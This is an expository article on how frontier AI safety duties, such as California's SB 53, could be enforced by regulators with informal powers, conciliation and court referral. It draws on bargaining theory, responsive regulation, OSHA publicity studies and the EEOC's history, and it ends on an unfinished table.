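# Enforcing Frontier AI Rules Through Informal Powers, Conciliation and Court Referral

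## What is a regulator with informal powers and a court behind it?

A regulator with informal powers and a court behind it is a public body that investigates companies, tries to settle problems by agreement, and asks a court to decide the cases it cannot settle. Its *informal powers* are to ask, advise, recommend, negotiate and publish, none of which binds a company. It lacks *order-making power*, the power to bind a company by its own decision without first going to court. Canada's federal privacy commissioner works roughly this way.

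It is an open question whether the pattern could also work for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Several governments have recently written duties for those companies and chosen quite different ways of enforcing them.

### Frontier developers and their duties

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can serve many different tasks.) They chose the word "could" deliberately, because many safety measures have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. They also admitted that the definition was too loose for a statute, and legislators have since used numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect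 on January 1, 2026, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The duties look similar across laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found four in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks. Many also include incident reporting. In California, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such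 as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

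Companies decide much of the content of these duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which developers design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies check the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A large developer that departs from its own published framework violates SB 53, so enforcement disputes will often be about what the company promised and whether it did it.

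### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a country has a regulator of this kind, and a developer has published a framework promising that outside experts will test every major model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before release. In March, an engineer who has just left the company writes to the regulator. The engineer says that the outside experts tested an early version of a model, and that the company then trained it for six more weeks, mostly on programming, and released it without a second test.

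The regulator checks that the matter falls within its remit and opens an investigation. It asks the company for the test report, the training dates and access to the released model. The company must comply if the statute gives the regulator *information powers*, meaning legal powers to compel documents, testimony or model access. Otherwise it may decline. In this example, the company provides everything the regulator asked for.

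In May the regulator finds that the extra training changed the model enough that the framework called for a second test. It recommends that test, and also recommends that, until the results are in, the company switch off a feature that lets the model run code unsupervised. The company disagrees, which it is free to do because such a finding is a reasoned opinion with evidence attached and creates no new legal obligation.

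The two sides then move to *conciliation*, a structured attempt to agree on a remedy before any court case. The company offers a second test within eight weeks but refuses to change the code-running feature, which customers pay for. The regulator does not accept the offer. If it had, the offer would have become a *commitment*, a written promise to take stated measures. When a company gives such a promise to a court, it is an *undertaking*, and the court can punish a breach. The company also refuses the regulator's proposal for a *standstill*, a period in which the company does not release or expand the model while the concern is open.

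Talks fail in July, and the regulator makes a *court referral*. Depending on the statute, it either sues in its own name or passes the case to a public lawyer such as an attorney general, who may decide to drop it. The model is already on sale, so the application includes a request for *interim relief*, a temporary order that preserves the current situation until the court decides the case. The judge allows the company to keep the feature on for existing customers but forbids it to offer the feature to new ones.

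In November, the judge reads the framework as the regulator did and orders the company to commission the test and publish the result. This order, eight months after the engineer's letter, is the first specific remedy that binds the company, and ignoring it would be contempt of court. The possibility of such an order is the *court backstop*. It affects the earlier stages too, because a company that can guess in May how a judge would rule has a reason to settle then.

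### Five ways to enforce the same duty

The same broken promise would be handled differently under other designs. The table shows five of these designs in their pure form, though real systems often mix them.

| Design | Who can compel information | Who can order a remedy | Who can fine | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nobody; companies cooperate by agreement | Nobody | Nobody | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI in the United States |
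| Conciliation with court referral | The regulator, if it has information powers; otherwise only the court, once a case begins | A court | A court, if the statute provides for penalties | Canada's federal privacy commissioner |
| Direct suit by an attorney general | The attorney general, through court procedure and any subpoena powers | A court, if the law allows more than a penalty | A court | California, Illinois |
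| Administrative orders and fines | The regulator | The regulator, subject to appeal | The regulator, subject to appeal | The AI Office in the European Union |
| Licensing | The licensing authority, as a condition of the license | The authority, by refusing, suspending or limiting the license | The authority or a court | No full example; Illinois's registration rule comes closest |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that evaluates AI models. It has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and the wider federal framework of June 2026 is also voluntary, as CSIS recounts. Such agreements let officials see a model early but don't give the evaluators the power to hold it back. The wider government may still have binding powers. In the same month, it used an export control directive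 to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

An attorney general's suit ends before a judge, as a court referral does, but no specialist regulator has to investigate first and nobody has to attempt an agreement. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, but only the attorney general can sue under the penalty clause, which Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The clause provides only for money, so an order to repeat a test would have to rest on a settlement or another law. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins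 Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A company that needs a license has to persuade the authority before it releases a model, so delay hurts the company, whereas under the other four designs it can release the model and argue afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development, as an alternative to a supervisory authority that punishes violations. OpenAI argued for licensing in the same year. Political support has since shrunk, and CSIS found that the heaviest US state proposals failed while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. An element of licensing remains in Illinois, where the law firm Clark Hill lists a disclosure and registration requirement that restricts large developers' freedom to develop, deploy or operate frontier models from January 1, 2027.

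### Why "informal powers only" is ambiguous

People who say a regulator has only informal powers may mean that it cannot order a remedy, or that it cannot compel anything at all, including the release of a document. The invented complaint shows how different these two kinds of regulator are.

Without information powers, a regulator whose request the company refused would have only a letter from a former employee and whatever it could learn by using the public version of the model. It could publish a suspicion but would struggle to make a finding. In conciliation, it couldn't judge whether the company's offer was a good one, because only the company would know how much additional training the model had received. Referring the case to court would be risky because the regulator wouldn't know what the company's files contained. With information powers, the regulator still cannot order the second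 test, but it enters conciliation with the training dates, and the company knows that a judge will see them too.

A regulator's power to demand information must also be enforceable. If the regulator cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand, it must ask a court to enforce it, so even the investigation may depend on the court.

Reporting duties and audits can fill part of the gap, because they provide information without an official having to demand it. Illinois's audits begin in 2028. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors. But a routine report, such as a quarterly risk summary, could be accurate and still leave out six weeks of extra training, so the regulator would need some way to ask a follow-up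 question.

The distinction also affects how much we can learn from older regulators. If a privacy or equality body won good settlements while it had the power to summon witnesses, its record is weak evidence of how well an AI regulator would do if it could only ask for cooperation.

### Where existing bodies stand

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of such bodies. It covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. It excludes the United States and China, so it does not count CAISI or the state attorneys general.

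The 101 documents in the sample name 144 public bodies, of which 48 percent hold enforcement powers. Few of these were created specifically for AI. Only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies hold such powers: the European Commission's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far has only been proposed in a bill. Five of the nine bodies that Schwab and colleagues class as dedicated AI regulators have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the AI Office can act on what its evaluations find. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It can request information, run its own evaluations, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines.

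These figures depend on how the researchers coded each body's enforcement powers, which was as "Yes", "Limited", "Advisory only" or not applicable. The code shows whether the body has formal powers in general, even if it has never used them on AI, and does not reflect its staff or budget. A body appears only if one of the documents names it. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

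The five-of-nine figure is less alarming than it sounds. The five are the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart, and the German, Indian and Australian safety institutes. Governments set them up to test and study models, and most people would not call them regulators. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. So the figure mostly reflects the fact that governments created testing bodies before enforcement agencies. It is poor evidence of how a regulator designed for conciliation would fare, because none of the five was designed for it.

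The mapping does not show how many regulators already combine information powers with a court backstop, because its single entry on enforcement has no category for a body that can compel documents but must go to court for a remedy. The "limited" label, which 14 percent of the 144 bodies carry, seems the closest fit, but it would also fit a body that can issue small fines and cannot compel anything.

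Formal powers are also an imperfect guide to behavior, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that counts as soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its license. A Japanese interviewee told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The Emirati guidance is informal but backed by a formal sanction, and a court backstop is supposed to provide the same kind of backing. Most official recommendations in the sample lack it, since 126 of the 181 come from bodies without enforcement powers.

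Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments outside the EU lack legal authority more than technical skill. Britain, for example, has one of the most active testing institutes in their sample but no law on frontier AI development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced work. Britain already has people who can find a problem in a model, but it would still have to decide whether the new regulator could order the developer to fix it, or would have to try persuasion first and go to court if that failed.

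## Why would a company obey a regulator that cannot give orders?

The developer in the invented complaint read the regulator's finding in May and held out until a judge ruled in November. Another company might have run the second test at once. The choice depends largely on what a company expects a court to do and what it stands to gain or lose in the meantime.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

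The best-known account of how courts affect people who never go to trial comes from research on divorce. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) starts from the fact that most divorcing couples settle money and custody between themselves. Available estimates suggested that fewer than 10 percent of American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. In an English study, judges changed where the child would live in only 0.6 percent of uncontested cases.

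These couples still bargained with the law in mind, because each spouse had some idea of what a judge would award if the talks failed. Mnookin and Kornhauser called that expected award a bargaining endowment. Suppose the law gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. A father who wants more time can get it by offering something in return, such as money, but neither parent will accept a deal worse than going to court. *Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, 1982) later treated pretrial bargaining as a game in which the parties go to trial if bargaining breaks down.

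A regulator without order-making power gets its bargaining power from the remedy that a court would probably grant, so the remedies in a statute affect many cases that never reach a judge. If a judge could order a second safety test, the regulator can insist on that test in conciliation. If the statute provides only for a $1 million penalty, the company can treat $1 million as the most it could lose in court by refusing, and discount that by its chance of winning.

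Real courts are less predictable than the one in the custody example. Mnookin and Kornhauser imagined two parents who would draw straws for full custody if they couldn't agree. A parent who dislikes risk would accept less than half of the child's time to avoid the draw, while one who likes risk would hold out for more. Similarly, an AI developer facing a vague statutory duty might settle to avoid a bad precedent, or litigate in the hope of a ruling that permanently narrows the duty. Legal costs matter too, and a large developer can bear them more easily than most public bodies.

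How much the law influences private negotiations is disputed. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which drew on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, called it an open question and hypothesized that the answer depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers, and whom they ask for information. A frontier developer will involve lawyers from the regulator's first letter, so it should at least know what a court might do.

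The comparison with divorce is weakest on time. Most divorcing couples want to get on with their lives, whereas a company may earn money for as long as the dispute lasts. Mnookin and Kornhauser considered what people do when courts are too slow to enforce a promise. A father who pays child support monthly, instead of in a lump sum, can stop paying if the mother blocks his visits, and she can make visits difficult if he stops paying. Both tactics are quicker than a lawsuit, though courts mostly reject them. A regulator could similarly divide a settlement into small steps and close part of its investigation as the company completes each one.

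### Why persuasion may need a severe sanction in reserve

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections in industries that included coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found that some managers complied only when it was profitable and others did expensive things because they thought them right. Often the same person did both at different times. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, for-profit nursing homes frequently agreed to costly changes, and some managers told him they did so because it was the law.

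A regulator deals with both willing companies, which it will antagonize if it treats them as cheats, and cynical ones, which will take advantage of it if it trusts them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US price-control office during the Second World War. He thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

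Their solution was tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until a company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies. The political scientist John Scholz had reached the same rule by assuming that companies care only about costs. He used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by cheating in a single round but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. Braithwaite argued in an earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, that a rule is more likely to be sound if it follows from two opposite views of human motives, though he described his own theory as tentative.

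The *enforcement pyramid* is a more detailed version of tit-for-tat. In the standard example, the regulator begins with persuasion and then moves, if the company still refuses, to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal prosecution, the suspension of a license and finally its permanent loss. Most cases should end at the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that this depends on two features of the pyramid:

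- **Its steps.** A broadcasting regulator whose only sanction is to take a station off the air cannot use it for an ordinary offense, and the station knows that. Smaller sanctions give the regulator something it can credibly do next.
- **Its height.** The worse the final sanction, the more reason a company has to settle early. If a legislature removes the severe sanctions in order to encourage cooperation, it may therefore get less cooperation.

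Langbein and Kerwin showed that a rational firm may delay complying even when compliance would be cheap, because waiting postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss their model and reply that delay stops benefiting the firm if penalties and inspections increase while it holds out.

A regulator that can refer cases to court has a kind of enforcement pyramid, which runs from a private recommendation up to punishment for contempt. But the regulator controls only the steps below court referral, and a judge controls those above it. If the judge can impose at most a small fine, the theory predicts that the regulator's persuasion will also be weak.

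There was little direct evidence for that prediction when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found that some had enormous powers they almost never used, including the central bank, which could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns", but the data were not enough to determine whether they achieved more than others. Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors suggests that a regulator can sometimes manage without such powers. The fines were tiny, so inspectors made prosecution sound inevitable and talked about the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last in a country as litigious as the United States, where one determined company could expose it. A frontier developer could afford to do so.

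Braithwaite later adapted the pyramid for poor countries because, as he explains in *Responsive regulation*, regulators there are often too weak to get tough with powerful corporations on their own. He proposed that they escalate by bringing in a wider network of other bodies. An AI regulator that cannot issue orders might similarly enlist the developer's insurers, business customers or other regulators.

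### When does it pay to wait for the court?

A simple inequality shows how the company's choice depends on time. Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will defy the regulator if

g × T > q × F + r

Here g is the company's weekly gain from not complying, T is the number of weeks until a binding order, q is the chance that it loses in court, F is the fine, and r is the reputational loss from defiance. The left side is the company's gain from waiting, and the right side is its expected loss from doing so.

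Suppose the company gains $20 million a week by not complying, has an even chance of losing the case, and faces a fine of $1 million, the most that California's law allows for one violation. It also expects $100 million in damage to its reputation. Its expected loss from refusing is then 0.5 × $1 million + $100 million, or $100.5 million, and it gains that much in about five weeks. If it expects an order sooner than that, it should comply. In the invented complaint, about 26 weeks passed between the regulator's finding and the final order, long enough for the company to gain $520 million.

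Almost all of the deterrence in this example comes from r. Without it, the fine would cancel out only about four hours of gains. With r at $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $840 million to make a 26-week wait unprofitable. Faster court action would deter much more effectively than a larger fine. If a court could end the gain with an interim order in the fourth week, the company would have earned only $80 million and would do better to comply. Making the fine a hundred times larger, without the faster order, would move the break-even point only from five weeks to seven and a half.

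Now replace the fixed fine with a penalty of d dollars for each day of the violation, and set r to zero. The expected penalty is q × 7d × T. Because T is now on both sides, it cancels, and the company defies the regulator if

g > 7 × q × d

At $1 million a day, the expected penalty is $3.5 million a week, far below the gain of $20 million, so the company keeps violating the rule. At $10 million a day, the expected penalty is $35 million a week, and defiance loses money however long the court takes. The break-even point is about $5.7 million a day. These figures hold only if the judge applies the penalty from the first day of the violation. If it starts only after a ruling, the company keeps everything it earned before then.

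A daily penalty also makes the strength of the regulator's legal case more important. At $10 million a day, the company will comply only if it thinks its chance of losing is at least 29 percent. In the first example, raising q from 50 to 90 percent would hardly change the break-even time, because the damage to the company's reputation does not depend on the judgment.

The value of r includes only the damage that the company could avoid by complying. If the regulator publishes the same critical finding whatever the company does, the resulting damage gives the company no reason to run the test. To use publicity as an incentive, a regulator has to make its later statements depend on the company's response, for instance by reporting prominently when the company has fixed the problem.

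The inequality leaves out several reasons to comply:

- **Repeated dealings.** The company will meet the same regulator over its next model, and a reputation for stalling may bring closer scrutiny.
- **Staff opinion.** Employees may object, leave or talk to the press. They may also help the regulator from inside. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who privately asked inspectors to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for.
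- **Safety motives.** Some managers will want the second test for its own sake once an outsider has pointed out the gap.
- **Liability.** If the model later helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims' lawyers will ask why the company ignored an official warning.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. A company may fear that one concession will lead to further demands, or that a pause of a few weeks will let a rival take customers who won't return. The regulator also has to guess g, which the company knows and has no reason to reveal.

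### How much does bad publicity matter?

If fines are small and courts are slow, a regulator without order-making power relies heavily on r. The best evidence that publicity can change companies' behavior comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Ayres and Braithwaite had criticized OSHA for constant small fines that soured relations with companies and deterred few of them. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases nationwide about its larger penalties, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied their effects.

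OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when a penalty passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2014) explains in an early draft that it was largely chance whether a penalty fell just above or just below the cutoff, so the two groups of workplaces should have differed only in publicity. Johnson compared the violations that inspectors later found at *other* workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of the penalized ones. The analysis corrects for cases where OSHA did not follow its cutoff rule.

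The appendix to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* reports that a press release reduced later violations at neighboring workplaces by 1.68 per inspection, or 73 percent, from an average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a drop of about 20 percent. Within 50 kilometers the drop was about 30 percent. The improvement was still visible in the third year. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as a single press release, though he said in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that the figure rests on some assumptions.

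Publicity reduced violations only where unions were strong. There, violations at workplaces within ten kilometers fell by about three quarters. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more bargaining power and unions help them use it. Employers seem to have feared their own workers more than the disapproval of newspaper readers.

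This evidence is encouraging for an AI regulator, but it has some large gaps. OSHA's press releases announced penalties it had already imposed, and news that a regulator has made a recommendation may attract less attention. The clearest effects were on other companies, while r in the inequality is the named company's own loss. The named workplaces also had fewer violations at later inspections, but when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the estimate shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, although those whom rival companies want to hire have bargaining power. Johnson did not estimate the dollar value of a company's reputation, so the $100 million in the worked example is a guess. The true figure could be close to zero for a developer whose customers and staff don't care about the finding.

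### Promises that companies choose to make

Conciliation usually aims at a commitment, so it matters whether companies keep promises that nobody forced them to make. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster by a factor s. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

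The results depend on p, the probability of disaster. If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers tend to choose safety without any rules. If p is below 1 − 1/s, they are better off as a group skipping the precautions. Between these values, they would all do better if everyone took the precautions, but competition pushes developers to skip them. With s = 1.5, this dilemma covers disaster risks from 33 to 78 percent.

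In the model, punishing everyone who skips precautions helps with the dilemma, but at low risk it also suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group, and a regulator often can't tell in advance how risky a new technology is. Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers promise each other to be safe. A developer that breaks a mutual promise is slowed down as punishment, while one that openly refuses to promise goes unpunished. In simulations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best, making promises available reduced unsafe behavior in most of the dilemma range, and fast development at low risk continued. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution did the punishing. When punishment was inefficient, some players began to make promises and break them.

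The model leaves out much of what makes a real regulator's job hard. Players can see who cheated, and punishment follows without a court case, so in the earlier inequality T is close to zero and q is close to one. The disaster harms only the developer that caused it, and counting injured members of the public would shrink the range in which skipping precautions looks beneficial. The promises are also mutual, and part of their appeal is that a rival will be careful in return. A regulator negotiating with a single company cannot offer that.

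Even so, the result is useful for designing commitments. A regulator can let companies decide whether to promise something, provided that breaking the promise has quick and reliable consequences. Unlike players in the model, large developers in California cannot openly refuse to make promises, but one that wants to avoid punishment can come close by promising very little in its framework.

### The rule-of-law objection

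Some lawyers worry that informal pressure is too strong rather than too weak, because officials can use it to get things the law does not entitle them to.

In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended informal pressure. He used "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which an agency tells companies how to behave and hints at what it may do otherwise. He thought such threats make sense when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, although most legal writers saw them as a way around proper procedure. A formal rule, he argued, would turn poor guesses into law that lasts for years and spends part of that time in litigation, and doing nothing would leave the public without a say as the industry takes shape. He thought threats were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

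In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company settled and paid $15,000.

Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, read the same case as a warning. Madison River, a small company, had given in to a demand that the commission probably could not have enforced. The commission had never made Powell's freedoms into a rule, and courts later held repeatedly that it lacked the power to regulate the internet in this way. The company admitted no wrongdoing and did not accept that the commission had any authority over the matter.

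Brito mainly argued that Wu had offered a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start drafting a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. American law also allows expedited rules in an emergency. Threats let officials skip finding out whether anything is wrong. Wu had also cited clothing sold as bamboo, and Brito pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission had sent warning letters to 78 retailers without any apparent evidence that they were mislabeling their goods. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo describes critics' similar complaint that agencies follow their supposedly optional guidance so rigidly that companies feel they must follow it too.

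The inequality helps explain why Brito's objection is serious. Suppose a regulator asks for a three-week pause that no statute authorizes. The pause would cost the company $60 million, and a public refusal would cost it $100 million in reputation. The company will pause, even if it is certain it would win in court. When r is large, a regulator can obtain an unjustified concession as easily as a justified one.

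This objection applies less to a regulator that takes unresolved cases to court than to the agencies Wu had in mind, because such a regulator enforces duties that a legislature has enacted and must eventually persuade a judge. Information powers help too, since they let it establish the facts before it makes a demand. Wu's argument also loses some force where a frontier AI law already exists, because officials there do not have to choose between making a threat and doing nothing. Brito's point is strongest when the regulator asks for something the statute doesn't mention, such as a standstill, or when a company settles only to avoid bad press.

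In the United States, the Constitution further limits how a regulator can use informal powers and the threat of court referral. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could refer cases to the state's attorney general for prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this pressure was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to order anything.

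The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had been New York's chief financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if the company stopped insuring gun groups. The case was at an early stage, so the Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, but it held unanimously that, if they were, Vullo had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress views they dislike.

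An American AI regulator could still warn a developer that it will refer a broken testing promise to court unless the company runs the test. The warning concerns a legal duty, and its purpose is unrelated to anyone's opinions. The regulator would be in legal trouble if it offered to overlook late incident reports in exchange for the company dropping a customer whose politics officials disliked, or if it threatened an investigation because executives had criticized a bill. Requests to change what a model tells its users would be harder to judge, since a developer could argue that the model's answers are protected speech.

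## How did conciliation and court referral work in other fields?

If companies negotiate with a possible lawsuit in mind, a regulator should get more out of negotiation once it can sue. In 1972, Congress let the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, sue private employers. For the seven years before that, the agency could only investigate and negotiate. Britain's Race Relations Board gained the right to sue in 1968.

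### The EEOC before it could sue

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Occhialino and Vail describe the compromise behind it, which let the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) receive, investigate and conciliate complaints but gave it no power to enforce the law. When a worker filed a complaint, known as a charge, and an investigator found reasonable cause to believe it, the agency tried to negotiate a remedy with the employer. If that failed, the worker could sue on their own, and the Attorney General could sue over a wider pattern of discrimination.

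The EEOC opened in July 1965 with about 100 staff, mostly on loan from other agencies, and nearly 1,000 charges already waiting. The government had expected 2,000 charges in the first year, but the agency received 8,852, according to *1965*, a chapter of the EEOC's official history. Civil rights groups called the agency a "toothless tiger". It still influenced the law by filing briefs in workers' own lawsuits, which helped judges decide what counted as discrimination.

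Congressional hearings in 1971 found little progress for Black, Hispanic or female workers in any occupation, according to the EEOC's *The 1970s*, and members of Congress became convinced that voluntary compliance was inadequate. They also complained that the EEOC settled fewer than half of the cases in which it had reason to believe an employer had discriminated.

Supporters of a stronger agency disagreed about how to strengthen it. The EEOC's timeline of the period mentions bills that would have let it issue binding cease-and-desist orders. Congress instead passed the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1972, which let the agency sue private employers if conciliation failed and sent cases against state and local governments to the Attorney General. The act also extended Title VII to those governments and to employers with as few as 15 workers, down from 25.

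Supporters expected the change to give workers a remedy when talks failed and to make employers settle more often because a lawsuit might follow.

### What the right to sue changed

The second benefit barely appeared. The Comptroller General of the United States, who heads Congress's audit office, reported the settlement rates in *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Has Made Limited Progress* (1976). In the six fiscal years before the change, the EEOC settled 47.8 percent of the cases in which it believed discrimination had occurred, compared with 49.2 percent in the next three years.

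The most likely explanation is that employers who refused to settle still had little to fear. The agency failed to settle more than 12,800 charges in those three years, and by June 1975 it had won favorable court settlements for about 1 percent of them. The rate was low partly because the agency first had to hire and organize lawyers. It filed six lawsuits in fiscal year 1972 and 229 in fiscal year 1975.

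But its lawyers rejected about 80 percent of the charges they reviewed in 1975. Investigators needed only "reasonable cause" to begin conciliation, but the lawyers needed enough evidence to win a trial, which many files lacked. The Atlanta litigation center rejected 45 percent, compared with 89 percent at two other centers the auditors examined. Atlanta's lawyers helped train investigators, gave them a checklist of common reasons for rejection, and spent time in their offices.

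Delay weakened the agency further. New charges rose from 12,148 in fiscal year 1969 to 71,023 in 1975. Staff positions roughly quadrupled, but an average charge still took about two years. The agency's records listed 126,340 open charges in June 1975. The Comptroller General warned that this count was unreliable. One district had cut its recorded backlog by 37 percent just by removing charges it had already closed.

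Many workers gave up or lost touch with the agency while they waited. Of the 98,135 charges that the EEOC closed between July 1972 and March 1975, only 11 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, and 61 percent closed for administrative reasons. The auditors looked at 441 cases that five offices had closed because the worker failed to proceed. In two thirds of them, the worker had not answered a request for information or the agency could not find them.

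The EEOC also tried letting large employers investigate charges against themselves and propose settlements. At one communications company, this resolved 284 charges in six months of 1974. Another 1,423 went back to the agency because the workers rejected the company's offers. The agency had not checked the quality of the completed settlements.

The EEOC eventually reduced its backlog through better procedures, without any new power to punish employers. From 1977 it had skilled professionals conduct the first interviews, brought workers and employers together early to establish the facts, and moved its lawyers into the same offices as the investigators. Pending charges fell from nearly 95,000 to under 50,000 by 1981, according to the agency's *Prelude to the 1980s*.

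### Can a company go to court over the talks themselves?

Title VII requires the EEOC to attempt conciliation before it sues, which gave employers a new defense that the agency had not tried hard enough.

Mach Mining, a coal company, made this argument after a woman complained that it had refused to hire her as a miner because of her sex. The EEOC found reasonable cause to believe the complaint was true and invited the company to conciliate. About a year later, the agency wrote that conciliation had failed, and then it sued. The company wanted the judge to examine whether the agency had negotiated in good faith.

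The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test in *Mach Mining v. EEOC* (2015). The company had taken the test from labor law, which obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith. Title VII contains no such mutual duty, and the Court thought Congress had left the agency free to decide how to negotiate and when to stop. A judge applying the company's test would also have needed evidence of what each side had said in the talks, which Title VII keeps confidential.

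SCOTUSblog's *Mach Mining v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* reports that the Court allowed judges to check whether the EEOC attempted conciliation, but only narrowly. The agency must tell the employer what it allegedly did and which workers it allegedly harmed, and must give it a chance to discuss a remedy. A sworn statement from the agency is normally enough to prove that it did so. If it did not, the judge orders it to try again rather than dismissing the case.

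If an AI statute made conciliation a condition of suing, the same dispute would likely arise, and a developer could keep selling its product while the court heard it. Legislators could avoid most of the delay by writing the narrow test into the law.

*Mach Mining* left open how much an agency should tell the employer as a matter of good practice. The EEOC's *Update of Commission's Conciliation Procedures* (2021) required the agency to disclose the main facts and legal grounds behind its findings and demands. About a third of employers were refusing to take part in conciliation after a finding against them, and business lawyers complained of large demands with little explanation. Opponents of the rule, including former EEOC officials, sent 33 of the 58 public comments. Congress overturned it within months, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2022), a yearly review by a law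 firm that represents employers. The rule was in force too briefly to show whether better explanations would have led more employers to take part.

### Conciliation at the EEOC today

In fiscal year 2025, 34.5 percent of the EEOC's conciliation attempts succeeded, recovering $52.2 million, according to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). The rate for 2016 to 2019 was 41 percent, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Older EEOC counts imply lower rates of about 26 percent in 1997 (1,041 of 4,041 conciliations) and about 31 percent in 2008 (1,128 of 3,693).

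| Fiscal years | Share settled | Settlements included |
|---|---|---|
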